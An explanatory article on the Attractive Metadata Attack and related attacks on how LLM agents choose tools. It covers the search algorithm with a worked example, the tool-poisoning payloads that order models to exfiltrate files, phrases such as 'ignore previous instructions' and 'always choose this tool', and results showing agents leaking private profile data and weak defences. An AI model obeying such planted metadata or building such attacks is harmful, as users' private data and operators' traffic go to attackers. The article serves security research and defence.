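# The Attractive Metadata Attack on how AI agents choose tools

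## How agents choose tools, and the attacks known before August 2025

The Attractive Metadata Attack (AMA) gets AI agents to call malicious software by rewriting the text that describes the software to them. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by deciding on steps and calling outside programs, known as tools, such as a weather service or a database query. A tool's metadata consists of its name, its description and its parameter schema (the list of inputs the agent must fill in). AMA uses a language model to revise this metadata repeatedly until agents prefer the attacker's tool. Mo, Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, which appeared in August 2025 and which they presented at that year's NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They reported success rates of 81 to 95% when the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools. The attack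 matters because agents handle private data and often draw their tools from open catalogues. It is also hard to detect, because the finished metadata contains no command for a filter to catch and looks like an ordinary, if flattering, product description.

### From query to tool call

Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, a later study of the same weakness, set out the choice of a tool formally. The software around the model joins three pieces of text into one input: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the definitions of all available tools, and the user's query. The model then generates a call, which names a tool and supplies values for its parameters. For a given tool *t*, what counts is the probability

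P(call to *t* | system prompt + definitions of all tools, including *t* + query).

An attacker who controls the metadata of *t* looks for the wording that maximizes this probability summed over many queries. Researchers estimate the probability by giving the agent a set of queries and recording the share on which it chooses the tool. This share is called the tool's invocation probability.

Suppose an agent has two weather tools, CityWeather and SkyReport, that take a city name, fetch readings from the same station, and have the same one-line description. If a user asks whether to take an umbrella in Oslo, either tool would work, so the agent's choice depends on incidental features of the text, such as the order in which the tools are listed. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 two functionally identical tools with the same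 description. The model correctly used the first in 80.2% of test cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 76.7% and 0.0%.

Suppose the maker of SkyReport adds a line falsely claiming that it draws on more stations than any other service. Nothing in the selection step checks this claim. The model receives the metadata but never the code. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) point out in *Spoofing the Toolbox* that even after the call, the model receives only the message that the tool returns. A malicious tool can therefore deliver a correct forecast while secretly doing something else.

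A short list of tools fits into the model's input, but a list of thousands has to be narrowed first by a retrieval step. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a retriever turns the query and each tool's metadata into vectors and passes the few tools most similar to the query to the model, which picks one. The retriever relies on the same unverified text as the model. An attacker has to get the tool retrieved and then chosen, and wording that gets it retrieved may do little to get it chosen.

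### Who writes the metadata

OpenAI introduced a general mechanism for calling tools in 2023, but developers still had to define each connection by hand. In late 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents discover, read about and call tools. *MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A client inside the host manages the connections to servers, and each server offers one or more tools. In the umbrella case, the host gives the model the question together with the names and descriptions of the connected tools. The model requests one, the host forwards the request to the right server, and the server returns the forecast by the same route.

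Whoever publishes a server writes its metadata. By May 2025 some third-party platforms already offered more than 13,000 servers. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) lists the official MCP Registry, Smithery, Glama, mcp.so and OpenAI's GPT Store as open catalogues where publishing takes little more than a free GitHub account or a cheap domain name. By default nobody vets the publisher's identity or reviews the content in advance, and moderators typically act only after an agent has used the entry. A listed tool reaches an agent only if somebody installs the server or the agent's retriever searches the catalogue. The attacks on tool choice mostly assume that one of these has already happened.

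The motive may be to divert income from competing servers rather than to steal. Many servers charge for use or carry advertising, and several often offer much the same service. Wang and colleagues estimate that attackers could divert over $200,000 a year from web search servers alone, and they consider this figure conservative.

### Earlier attacks, June 2024 to May 2025

Most of the early work concerned prompt injection, which in the narrow sense means placing instructions in text that a model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's wishes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, June 2024) attributes the weakness to language models operating directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. AgentDojo is a test environment with 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security test cases. Its main attack, the "important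 message", is written as a note from the user asking the agent to do another job first. In a comparison of phrasings on GPT-4o, it achieved the attacker's goal in 57.7% of cases, compared with 5.4% for a plain order to ignore previous instructions.

Dai and colleagues credit AgentDojo with an IMPORTANT tag in a tool's description that sways the choice of tool. The prompt that Debenedetti and colleagues printed in AgentDojo has an INFORMATION tag instead, and they placed it in data that tools return, such as emails and web pages, so it takes effect after the agent has picked a tool. The IMPORTANT tag in a tool description comes from an April 2025 notice by the security company Invariant Labs. Two people who co-wrote AgentDojo also wrote that notice, which may explain the mix-up.

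An attack on the choice itself also appeared in June 2024. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr edited web pages and the descriptions of chatbot plugins, the forerunners of today's tools. In tests with competing news plugins on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the model was up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a plugin with an edited description as a comparable rival. Some of the edits contained no instructions. Moderate praise had no effect, but highly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its competitors worked. They also found that every provider had a reason to use the attack, and that when several did, all of them lost traffic.

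In December 2024, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described an attack on the retrieval step, called ToolCommander, in *From Allies to Adversaries*. When they had access to the retriever's internals, they appended a string of characters to the planted tool's description and used an optimizer to adjust the string until the tool's vector was close to the vectors of the target queries. Without that access, they joined the target queries together and used them as the description. Once an agent called the planted tool, the tool captured the user's query, which gave the attacker better queries to target. In a second stage, the tool's responses steered the agent, for instance by falsely reporting that other tools were out of order.

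Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025, described an attack that places commands in the tool description, which it named tool poisoning. Its demonstration tool adds two numbers. Below a harmless first line, the description has a block marked IMPORTANT that orders the model to read private files and pass their contents along in a spare parameter. Cursor showed the user only a simplified summary, which hid the order. In a second experiment, a malicious tool's description contained false rules for a trusted email tool, and the agent sent all the user's emails to the attacker. The agent did not need to call the malicious tool. A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it. None of these demonstrations involved rival tools, so they don't show whether a description can make an agent choose one tool over another.

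Later that month, Shi and colleagues combined retrieval and command in ToolHijacker, which splits the tool's description in two. The first part states what the tool does, in words that a language model composes from sample queries so that the retriever ranks the tool highly. The second part is optimized to make the model select the tool and tends to be an order; Dai and colleagues give "always choose this tool" as an example. The attacker needs no access to the real agent because all the optimization uses stand-ins, including a surrogate model on which the attacker tests candidates in place of the target. With Llama-3.3-70B as the surrogate and GPT-4o as the target, ToolHijacker succeeded in 96.43% of trials on MetaTool, a public collection of tool-use tasks.

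Two papers in May 2025 described attacks that persuade agents to choose a tool instead of ordering them to. In the MPMA study, which AAAI published in 2026, Wang and colleagues first tried a crude method, adding a sentence of extravagant praise to the start of the description or the word "best" to the start of the name. In most settings this succeeded every time, in tests of ten queries per server. A human reviewer would probably notice such changes, so Wang and colleagues then developed GAPMA. In this method, GPT-4o rewrites the description in one of four advertising styles (authoritative, emotional, exaggerated or subliminal), and a genetic algorithm produces variants by altering and combining the results. In each round GPT-4o keeps the variants that look least suspicious. The search never checks whether agents choose the tool more often, so any influence on the agent has to come from the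 advertising style.

Faghih and colleagues measured how much single phrases in a tool's description change how often models use it. They offered the model two copies of a tool, edited the description of one, and ran every case in both orders to cancel the effect of position. On GPT-4.1, a suffix presenting the tool as the most effective for its purpose brought it 4.4 times as much correct use as the original. With an added request to call it whenever possible, the ratio rose to 7.5. Saying only that the tool is actively maintained gave a ratio of 4.3 on GPT-4.1 but 1.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. A claim without any command can therefore produce much of the effect, at least on some models. This is somewhat at odds with the weak effect of praise that Nestaas and colleagues found. The set-ups may explain the difference, because the news plugins in that study offered different sources, while the tools of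 Faghih and colleagues were identical, so a small hint could decide the choice.

### What was new in AMA

Mo and colleagues call AMA the first attack that modifies tool metadata to get agents to call a tool without prompt injection or abnormal outputs. That claim is hard to accept without qualification, given the dates and methods of earlier work.

| Attack | First posted | Command in the attacker's text | What an automated search improves |
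|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin descriptions (Nestaas and colleagues) | June 2024 | In some versions | No search |
| ToolCommander (Wang and colleagues) | December 2024 | Yes, in the tool's responses | Retrieval |
| Tool poisoning (Invariant Labs) | April 2025 | Yes | No search |
| ToolHijacker (Shi and colleagues) | April 2025 | Yes | Retrieval and selection |
| GAPMA (Wang and colleagues) | May 2025 | No | Unsuspicious wording |
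| Persuasive suffixes (Faghih and colleagues) | May 2025 | In some versions | No search |
| AMA (Mo and colleagues) | August 2025 | No | Selection |

ToolHijacker, GAPMA and the persuasive suffixes all altered metadata to attract calls, and all were public three or four months before AMA. The words "without prompt injection" exclude ToolHijacker. They do not exclude GAPMA, or the exaggerated plugin claims of June 2024. (Such claims are common in this literature. Shi and colleagues describe ToolHijacker as the first prompt injection attack on tool selection, and Wang and colleagues make a similar claim for preference manipulation under MCP.)

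AMA does seem to be new in combining an automated search that scores candidates by how often agents choose them with final metadata that is plausible and free of commands. ToolHijacker also searches for text that gets a tool selected, but the text it produces contains orders. GAPMA's search avoids orders but does not aim at selection. AMA also rewrites the parameter schema, which ToolHijacker, GAPMA and the persuasive suffixes do not change. The schema offers another place for attractive wording, and it also defines the parameters through which the agent hands over data.

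Whether the Attractive Metadata Attack (AMA) counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. Mo and colleagues distinguish it from "prompt-side" attacks, which alter prompts so that the agent carries out wrong instructions, and from "tool-side" attacks, in which the tool returns false or malicious results. In their account, an agent under AMA still does what its user asked. It picks the tool that looks best for the job based on correctly formatted, sensible metadata, and nobody has told it to ignore the user's wishes. The narrow definition in AgentDojo, which requires inserted instructions, supports this distinction.

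Under a broader definition, AMA counts as prompt injection. Wang and colleagues class their own MPMA, including GAPMA, as a specialized form of prompt injection because the manipulative wording in a tool's name and description becomes part of the model's input and changes its decision. AMA fits that description exactly. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about MCP in April 2025, similarly said the central problem of prompt injection is that language models readily trust any source of convincing text. AMA's search produces such text.

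Nestaas and colleagues had already distinguished injected instructions from persuasion as ways to manipulate a model's preferences, and warned that a successful defence against the first may not stop the second. A detector that looks for injected instructions would find none in AMA's metadata. One that also looked for persuasion would have to tell false claims from honest advertising, which would require evidence about the tool from outside the metadata.

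## How the attack optimizes a tool's name and description

Mo and colleagues assume that an AMA attacker can publish a tool and download public tool datasets such as ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 real programming interfaces with sample queries. The attacker has no access to the agent's architecture, training data, system prompt or model weights. That rules out methods that need a component's internals, such as the character strings that one version of ToolCommander tunes against a retriever. The attacker therefore works by trial and error, writing some metadata, seeing which tool an agent picks, and revising.

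### What the attacker can observe

AMA treats the agent's choice as the outcome of a hidden scoring function, S. Liu (2026), in *智能体中的工具调用攻击* ("Tool-calling attacks on agents"), a set of seminar slides from the Beijing Institute of Technology, lists the inputs to this function. They are the user's query, the agent's current observation (for instance, an earlier tool's reply), the system prompt and the tool's metadata. The agent picks the tool with the highest score:

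chosen tool = the *t* that maximizes S(query, observation, system prompt, metadata of *t*)

S is a modelling device, because a language model writes out a tool call piece by piece and need not compute a separate score for each tool. The notation is useful because it separates the metadata, the only input the attacker controls, from everything else.

The attacker sees only which tool ranked first, not the value of S. On a single query, a tool that lost narrowly looks the same as one that lost by a wide margin. Later researchers criticized this signal as too coarse. AMA gets a finer measure by running many queries and computing the tool's invocation probability, *p*.

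Measuring *p* requires an agent to experiment on, so the attacker has to build an imitation of the target. Liu counts this as a weakness of the method, since metadata tuned on the imitation may do less well on the real agent. According to the same slides, AMA's metadata transfers very well between language models and within a domain, but poorly between domains. Knowing the agent's domain therefore seems to matter more than knowing its language model.

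Sneh and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps ToolTweak, their own attack, which also rewrites a tool's name and description repeatedly. In tests on a DeepSeek model, the agent selected the attacker's tool 81.6% of the time when the attacker could see all the competing tools, and about 73% when the attacker could see only the malicious tool. The rate fell to about 60% when the attacker did not know the rival tools, the users' queries or the malicious tool's full schema. These figures don't apply directly to AMA because ToolTweak is a different procedure. They suggest that an attacker of this kind can succeed with rough guesses about the target, though less often.

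### The search, round by round

Mo and colleagues use terms from reinforcement learning to describe the search as a "state–action–value" problem. The state is the current set of malicious tools and their invocation probabilities. An action generates new tools, and the value is a number used to choose which of them to keep. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, no model's weights change. The generator, the language model that writes the metadata, can improve on earlier attempts only through in-context learning, because its prompt includes those attempts and their results.

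The procedure has four settings: the batch size *n*ₜ, the maximum number of rounds *K*, a weight λ and a stopping threshold τ.

1. The generator receives the test queries, the descriptions of the normal tools and a general instruction. It writes *n*ₜ malicious tools, each with a name, a description and a parameter schema.
2. The attacker offers each of these tools to the agent alongside the normal tools, runs all the test queries and records *p*. All *n*ₜ tools go forward at this point.
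3. Each tool in the current set becomes a parent. The generator sees the parent's metadata and its *p*, as well as the queries and the normal tools, and writes *n*ₜ new versions. With *n*ₜ parents, this makes *n*ₜ² new candidates.
4. The attacker measures *p* for every new candidate and computes its weighted value, V = *p* + λ(*p* − *p*_parent).
5. The *n*ₜ candidates with the highest V become the parents of the next round.
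6. The search stops when a tool reaches the threshold τ, or after *K* rounds.

AMA's search resembles the genetic algorithm in GAPMA, the advertising-style attack of May 2025, but each new tool in AMA has exactly one parent, so the search never combines two candidates. V does not penalize suspicious wording, which GAPMA's search was built to remove. If the finished metadata looks harmless, that is due to the generator's writing style and the instructions in its prompt.

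### A worked round

The numbers below are invented. They show one round with *n*ₜ = 3, λ = 0.5 and 20 test queries, so each query counts for 0.05.

| Parent | *p* of the parent | *p* of its three children | V of the three children |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.65, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.825, 0.375, 0.150 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.750, 0.525, 0.375 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.725, 0.650, 0.500 |

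A's best child has an invocation probability of 0.65, which is 0.35 higher than its parent's, so its weighted value is 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.825. B's best child has a higher probability, 0.70, but it improved on its parent by only 0.10, so it ranks lower, with a weighted value of 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.75. The three survivors are the best child from each of A, B and C. Ranking by *p* alone would have kept two of C's children, one of B's and none of A's.

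Rearranging the formula shows what λ does:

V = (1 + λ)*p* − λ*p*_parent

Children of the same parent have the same second term, so λ cannot change their order. It affects only comparisons between children of different parents, where it gives the child of the weaker parent an advantage. At λ = 0.5, this advantage is a third of the gap between the parents. A and B are 0.30 apart, so A's child would have outranked B's with any *p* above 0.60.

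V presumably rewards large jumps because they suggest a promising direction for further rewriting, but they may not always do so. A tool at 0.30 has far more room to improve than a tool at 0.80, whose children can gain at most 0.20. Some jumps will also be due to chance. If the 20 queries are a random sample of what users might ask, a measured *p* of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.11, and the difference between 0.65 and 0.70 is a single query.

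The example also shows that the algorithm as printed can lose a good candidate, because it picks the next set only from the new candidates and drops their parents. Parent C, at 0.80, was the best tool so far, but all three of its children scored lower, and the best tool in the new set scores 0.75. An attacker could prevent this without extra testing by selecting from parents and children together, since the parents' *p* is already known, or by keeping a separate record of the best tool found.

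The stopping rule is also ambiguous. In the paper's text, a tool must reach the threshold τ on every query, while the pseudocode compares τ with *p*, which is an average. With τ at 0.9 and 20 queries, the pseudocode would accept a tool that the agent chose 18 times. If the agent sees each query only once, the rule in the text would require all 20. If the two misses are of the same type, the tool may fail on a whole class of requests and still meet the average threshold. Liu follows the pseudocode, describing a search that ends once any tool's invocation probability reaches the threshold.

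### What the three mechanisms contribute

Mo and colleagues single out three features of the search: "generation traceability", weighted value and batches. Traceability means that every new tool carries a record of its parent. The record guides the generator by showing which text it is revising and how well that text did. It also supplies *p*_parent in the formula for V. Mo and colleagues say that traceability speeds up convergence.

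The weighted value lets a weak but fast-improving line survive alongside the strong ones, as A's did above. Writing several versions of each parent makes the search less dependent on any single rewrite, and a generator that produces three versions at once can try a different approach in each.

This is a reasonable design, but the published ablations (experiments that change one part of a method to see its effect) do not show how much each feature matters. As Liu describes them, one varies the number of parameters in the malicious tool's schema, and the other concerns how many rounds the search needs. Neither removes the parent records, the weighted value or the batches.

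Liu reports that AMA usually reaches a very high selection probability within two rounds, which suggests that the search mechanism contributes less than its description implies. In a search that short, V has little opportunity to affect the outcome, because it picks the parents for the second round and a tool crosses the threshold soon afterwards. Sneh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ToolTweak. On every model except Llama 3.1, the first revised name and description produced a large gain, and the selection rate then rose much more slowly.

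Prompt engineering alone, without AMA's search, is also fairly effective. In the original tests, it trailed AMA by 4 to 12 percentage points when the attacker knew the agent's domain and tools. So a capable language model, given the goal and shown competing tools, writes fairly attractive metadata even before the search improves it.

### Settings and cost

The AMA paper gives the search's configuration in an appendix, and later researchers have handled the settings in different ways. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai and colleagues ran the original code unmodified, with its default settings, once for each legitimate tool they wanted to displace. They used training queries for that tool as the test set.

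*ContextLeak* (2026), a study of malicious tools that extract the private contents of an agent's prompt, uses an adapted version of the search with a threshold of 0.9 and λ = 0.5, which are not necessarily the original's values. The adapted version optimizes only the tool's description. *ContextLeak* describes the score as a judge model's rating of each candidate's attractiveness, whereas the original score is the share of queries on which an agent picks the tool. A threshold of 0.9 may therefore be much easier or harder to reach with a judge's ratings than with an agent's actual choices.

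The cost follows from the steps above. A full search tests *n*ₜ candidates at the start and *n*ₜ² in each round:

candidates = *n*ₜ + *K* × *n*ₜ²

With the illustrative settings *n*ₜ = 3 and *K* = 5, this comes to 3 + 5 × 9 = 48 candidates. If the test set has 10 queries, the agent makes 480 choices. The generator needs only 16 calls, one for the first batch and three in each round, because each call produces a whole batch. A search that succeeds after two rounds would need 21 candidates and 210 choices. Batch size has the largest effect on the amount of work, because the number of candidates grows roughly with its square. Doubling *n*ₜ to 6 raises the total to 186 candidates and 1,860 choices.

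Computing cost, which Liu lists among AMA's drawbacks, is a weak objection at this scale. If each choice requires the agent to read 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), 480 choices use a little under a million tokens. That is modest for an attacker who hopes to collect data or fees from many users. The total would be higher if the attacker ran each task to the end instead of stopping once the agent had picked a tool. More test queries would also raise it, but they would make *p* more reliable.

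### Which parts of the metadata attract agents

The ablation on parameters did not show that agents are less likely to choose a tool that asks for more information. Liu reports no clear linear relationship between the number of parameters and the success rate, which was already close to its maximum with no parameters.

The attacker can therefore apparently add fields for the data they want to steal without losing many calls. AMA rewrites the schema along with the name and description, but the schema does not seem necessary for attracting the agent, since a tool with an empty schema does almost as well. Its main use to the attacker is probably to collect data. However, the experiment varied the number of parameters but not their wording, so an attractively phrased parameter might still help a little.

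Most of the attraction must then come from the name and description. Mo and colleagues found that certain phrases with a high weight in the metadata, such as "comprehensive" and "insight across domains", attract agents particularly strongly. Both are claims of breadth, which AMA's method of scoring candidates may encourage. AMA credits a tool separately for each query in the test set, so a description that seems to cover all the queries will tend to score higher than one that fits a few perfectly.

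*A2M* (2026), which studies a later attack on agents that use MCP, provides some support from a different search, one that starts from five hand-picked strategies for making a tool attractive. "Comprehensiveness" accounted for 31.6% of the metadata the search selected and "Resource Optimality" for 22.1%, with the other three strategies sharing the remaining 46.3%. An even split would have been 20% each. Breadth was therefore the most successful theme, but not the only one that worked.

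Neither result shows that the word "comprehensive" causes an agent to choose a tool. Language models often use such words in all kinds of product copy, so the words would probably appear in the candidates even if they didn't help. To test whether a phrase has an effect, researchers have to change only that phrase, as Faghih and colleagues did with their suffixes.

Liu reports that metadata written for one domain does not work nearly as well in another, so general claims of breadth cannot be the whole explanation. The text also has to fit the task. One description that Dai and colleagues obtained from AMA's code is a single sentence about adding relationships between entities to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. It contains no orders to the agent and no superlatives, and its most promotional phrase is "semantically rich".

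## Success rates and defences in the original study

Mo and colleagues tested AMA on agents doing ten simulated jobs, including IT operations, portfolio management and medical advice. The scenarios come from Agent Security Bench, an existing test environment for attacks on agents. All the agents used ReAct, a common pattern in which the model repeatedly reasons about the next step, calls a tool and reads the result. For private data, the study used invented user profiles with 11 fields, based on the public dataset AI4Privacy. The system prompt included an instruction not to disclose these fields.

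Three of the four main models were open: Google's Gemma-3 27B, Meta's LLaMA-3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 32B. The fourth was GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. An additional test used Qwen3-32B in its "thinking" mode, which makes the model reason at length before it acts. None of these was among the strongest models even in 2025. The study mainly varied the model inside one kind of agent and added a condition with MCP, although the abstract refers to "a range of popular LLM agents". It therefore can't show how much the agent's design matters, for instance whether asking the user before each tool call would help.

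### Settings and metrics

In the targeted setting, the attacker knows the agent's domain and the tools it has, such as a portfolio manager in finance. In the untargeted setting, the attacker knows neither. The study reports four metrics:

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the proportion of attacker-controlled tools that the agent calls. With one malicious tool per run, it is the share of runs in which the agent calls that tool.
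- **Task completion (TS)** is the rate at which the agent produces the intended workflow, calls tools correctly and gives a coherent answer that serves the user's goal.
- **Parameter response (PR)** is the fraction of the parameters specified by the attacker that the agent fills in.
- **Privacy leakage (PL)** compares the text that the attacker receives with the original private facts.

The definition of PL has an error or an omission. The paper describes it as an average normalized edit distance but also says that a higher value means more leakage. An edit distance counts the single-character changes that turn one text into another, so a perfect copy has a distance of zero. The reported scores must be a similarity, presumably one minus the distance. Liu also describes the metric as textual similarity. For example, if the profile has "12 Elm Street" and the agent passes on "12 Elm St", four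 of 13 characters are missing, so the normalized distance is 4/13, or 0.31, and the similarity is 69%.

### Success rates without defences

The study compares AMA with two other attacks. In the Prompt Attack, a language model writes attractive metadata from a carefully worded prompt, without AMA's search. The Injected Attack adds an explicit command to use the attacker's tool. The table gives each attack's ASR in per cent.

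| Model | AMA, targeted | Prompt Attack, targeted | Injected Attack, targeted | AMA, untargeted | Prompt Attack, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 95.58 | 83.60 | 85.40 | 83.10 | 73.80 |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 94.80 | 90.40 | 75.80 | 76.55 | 74.00 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 94.54 | 86.40 | 92.20 | 38.95 | 25.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.43 | 72.40 | 89.00 | 23.10 | 6.83 |

The headline range of 81 to 95% covers only the targeted setting. The simple average success rate over the four models is 92% in that setting and 55% in the untargeted one. Mo and colleagues call the untargeted performance "slightly reduced" and the attack still highly effective. That is fair for Gemma, whose success rate fell 12 points, and perhaps for LLaMA, whose rate fell 18, but it is hard to defend for Qwen-2.5 and GPT-4o-mini, whose rates fell 56 and 58.

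When the attacker knows the domain and the rival tools (the targeted setting), success rates for Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen-2.5 are within about a point of each other. Without that knowledge (the untargeted setting), the rate for Qwen-2.5 is less than half that for Gemma. One possible explanation is that tool choice in Qwen-2.5 and GPT-4o-mini depends more on whether a tool fits the task, so a generic description works less often. This would agree with the weak transfer between domains that Liu reports. It would be risky to conclude from GPT-4o-mini's lower targeted rate that commercial models are safer than open ones. The study has only one commercial model, and in the untargeted setting Qwen-2.5, an open model, is much closer to it than to Gemma or LLaMA.

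In the targeted setting, AMA's lead over the Prompt Attack is smallest on LLaMA, where the Prompt Attack already succeeded 90.40% of the time. In the untargeted setting, the lead ranges from 3 percentage points on LLaMA to 16 on GPT-4o-mini, where AMA's success rate is more than three times the Prompt Attack's. AMA's search is therefore most useful on models where ordinary promotional metadata is less effective.

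AMA also outperformed the explicit command by 2 to 19 points on all three open models, but did about 8 points worse on GPT-4o-mini. So attractive metadata can be as effective as a command, at least when the commands are as plain as these.

The rates also vary by scenario. In the targeted setting, the paper reports ASR above 90% in most scenarios and above 80% in the two weakest, e-commerce and academic search. If the scenarios have equal weight, this can't be true of GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 81.43%. Even if only six of the ten scenarios were above 90% and the other four above 80%, the average would be above 86%. The paper also gives no margins of error for its main results, so differences of a point or two may well be due to chance.

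### Combining AMA with a command

Mo and colleagues describe AMA as "orthogonal" to injection attacks, meaning that an attacker can combine the two for a stronger effect. In the targeted setting, the combination reached an ASR of between 95% and almost 100%. It outperformed AMA alone on every model except Gemma, where ASR was 0.25 points lower.

A rough calculation supports the claim for GPT-4o-mini. The command alone failed in 11% of runs and AMA alone in 18.6%. If the failures were independent, both would fail in about 2% of runs (0.11 × 0.186), and the combination failed in 2.4%. For Gemma, the same calculation predicts a failure rate of 0.6%, but the combination failed in 4.7% of runs.

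In the untargeted setting, combining AMA with the command gave success rates of 97% to almost 100% on every model, including GPT-4o-mini, where AMA alone reached 23.10%. Most of the improvement on GPT-4o-mini must come from the command, but the study has no untargeted result for the command alone, so it is unclear whether the attractive metadata contributed anything.

The combined attack may also require an attacker with more access. One of the study's defences, described below, weakens the Injected Attack by rewriting the user's query, which suggests that the injected command is in the query. An attacker who can only publish a tool has no obvious way to put a command there.

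### What the attacker received

Once an agent called the malicious tool, it handed over nearly all the data the tool requested. In the targeted setting, privacy leakage was 94.69% for Gemma, 94.80% for LLaMA, 92.63% for Qwen-2.5 and 81.12% for GPT-4o-mini. Assuming that the study averaged leakage over all runs, dividing these figures by the success rates gives a leakage per successful call of about 98% or more for every model. The same holds in the untargeted setting, where GPT-4o-mini's leakage was only 22.99% because it seldom called the tool.

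The instruction not to disclose the private fields therefore had almost no effect after the agent had chosen the tool. An agent has to fill in a tool's parameters to use it, and this requirement apparently outweighed the instruction. Mo and colleagues found that agents leaked almost every type of personal information. The only notable exception was credit card numbers, which the models treated more cautiously but still leaked.

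The study also tested whether the tool could collect the user's query and the role description in the agent's system prompt. In the targeted setting, leakage scores ranged from 75% (Gemma) to 96% (Qwen-2.5) for the query and from 70% (Qwen-2.5) to 97% (LLaMA) for the role description. In the untargeted setting, GPT-4o-mini leaked the least, with scores of 21% and 23%, and LLaMA the most, with 79% and 87%.

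The leaked queries are weaker evidence of harm than the leaked profiles, because many legitimate tools, such as search tools, also need the query or part of it. The role description is more useful to an attacker, since it reveals what the agent is for. An attacker who starts with no knowledge of the domain could use it to write better-targeted metadata, much as ToolCommander used captured queries. Mo and colleagues also mention a man-in-the-middle attack as a possible follow-up, in which the attacker secretly intercepts messages between two parties to read or alter them.

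### Effects on the user's task

Mo and colleagues say that AMA has "negligible impact" on the user's task. If so, users would have little reason to suspect an attack. The completion rates under AMA were as follows:

| Model | Tasks completed, targeted (%) | Tasks completed, untargeted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 98.42 | 99.30 |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 99.67 | 98.75 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 97.08 | 85.10 |
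| GPT-4o-mini | 85.86 | 46.30 |

The main results have no attack-free baseline, so they do not show how many tasks the agent would have completed without the malicious tool. The claim is still plausible for Gemma and LLaMA, because their completion rates under attack could hardly be higher, but for GPT-4o-mini the figures are not enough to confirm or reject it.

Other results suggest that AMA did not cause most of GPT-4o-mini's failures. Under the untargeted Prompt Attack, the agent called the malicious tool in only 6.83% of runs but completed just 40.83% of tasks, so at least 52% of runs must have failed without a malicious call. Under AMA, malicious calls became more common and completion rose to 46.30%. When the attacker added a command, the agent called the malicious tool in 97.20% of runs and completed 97.30% of tasks.

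It is odd that an agent completes more tasks when it calls a malicious tool more often. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini often called no tool without the command, which would count as a failure of both the task and the attack, and the command led it to call one. Or the scoring may have accepted a call to the malicious tool as a correct step in the workflow. That would considerably weaken the claim of negligible harm, since a high completion rate would not show that the user got a correct answer. Either explanation fits the results for the Injected Attack without defences, where the completion rate equals the attack success rate on all four models.

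It is also unclear from the paper whether the agent calls the malicious tool instead of the normal tools or in addition to them. ASR counts calls to the malicious tool, so a run in which the agent also used the proper tool would count as a success. In the umbrella example, the agent might ask both SkyReport and CityWeather and give the user a sound forecast, while SkyReport keeps a copy of the user's details. That would be enough for an attacker who wants data, but one who wants to take paying traffic from CityWeather needs the agent to choose SkyReport instead. An ASR of 95% does not show that this happened 95% of the time.

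Mo and colleagues' account of their experiments does not describe a malicious tool that completes the task by passing the request on to the correct tool while stealing the data. An attacker could build such a tool, and a machine-written online summary of the paper says that the malicious tool works this way.

### Rewriting the query and warning the agent

Mo and colleagues tried two defences that change the text the agent reads. Dynamic Prompt Rewriting, or Rewrite, rephrases the user's query to remove any inserted commands while keeping its meaning. Prompt Refuge, or Refuge, adds rules to the system prompt requiring the agent to reject tools whose metadata or behaviour looks hostile or abnormal. The table gives AMA's success rate in per cent under each defence and in the MCP condition.

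| Model and setting | No defence | Rewrite | Refuge | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B, targeted | 95.58 | 90.50 | 89.00 | 84.50 |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B, targeted | 94.80 | 96.93 | 90.40 | 85.78 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B, targeted | 94.54 | 94.92 | 94.46 | 88.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini, targeted | 81.43 | 81.15 | 77.14 | 81.05 |
| Gemma-3 27B, untargeted | 83.10 | 83.60 | 60.80 | 75.40 |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B, untargeted | 76.55 | 81.30 | 57.60 | 58.56 |
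| Qwen-2.5 32B, untargeted | 38.95 | 36.80 | 33.40 | 27.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini, untargeted | 23.10 | 26.57 | 11.17 | 20.33 |

Rewrite had little effect on AMA, and ASR rose slightly in five of the eight cases. This is expected, because Rewrite rephrases the question about the umbrella but leaves SkyReport's description unchanged. Rewrite did help against the Injected Attack, lowering ASR by 6 points on LLaMA and by 26 on GPT-4o-mini. Because it is a defence against a different attack, its failure against AMA is weak evidence of how hard AMA is to stop.

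Refuge is a better test because it has the agent examine the tools themselves. In the targeted setting, it lowered ASR by less than 7 points on every model and by only 0.1 on Qwen-2.5. In the untargeted setting, it lowered ASR by 22 points on Gemma, 19 on LLaMA, 12 on GPT-4o-mini (halving the rate) and 6 on Qwen-2.5. The paper's description of both defences as "nearly useless" is too harsh for Refuge in the untargeted setting, but the remaining ASR of around 60% on Gemma and LLaMA is far too high for safety.

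A plausible explanation for the difference between the settings is that metadata written for a particular domain looks like that of any other tool there, so a warning to avoid abnormal tools does not help the agent identify it. A tool written without knowledge of the domain is more likely to look out of place. The extra search does not seem to explain why the warning fails, since Refuge had similarly uneven effects on the Prompt Attack.

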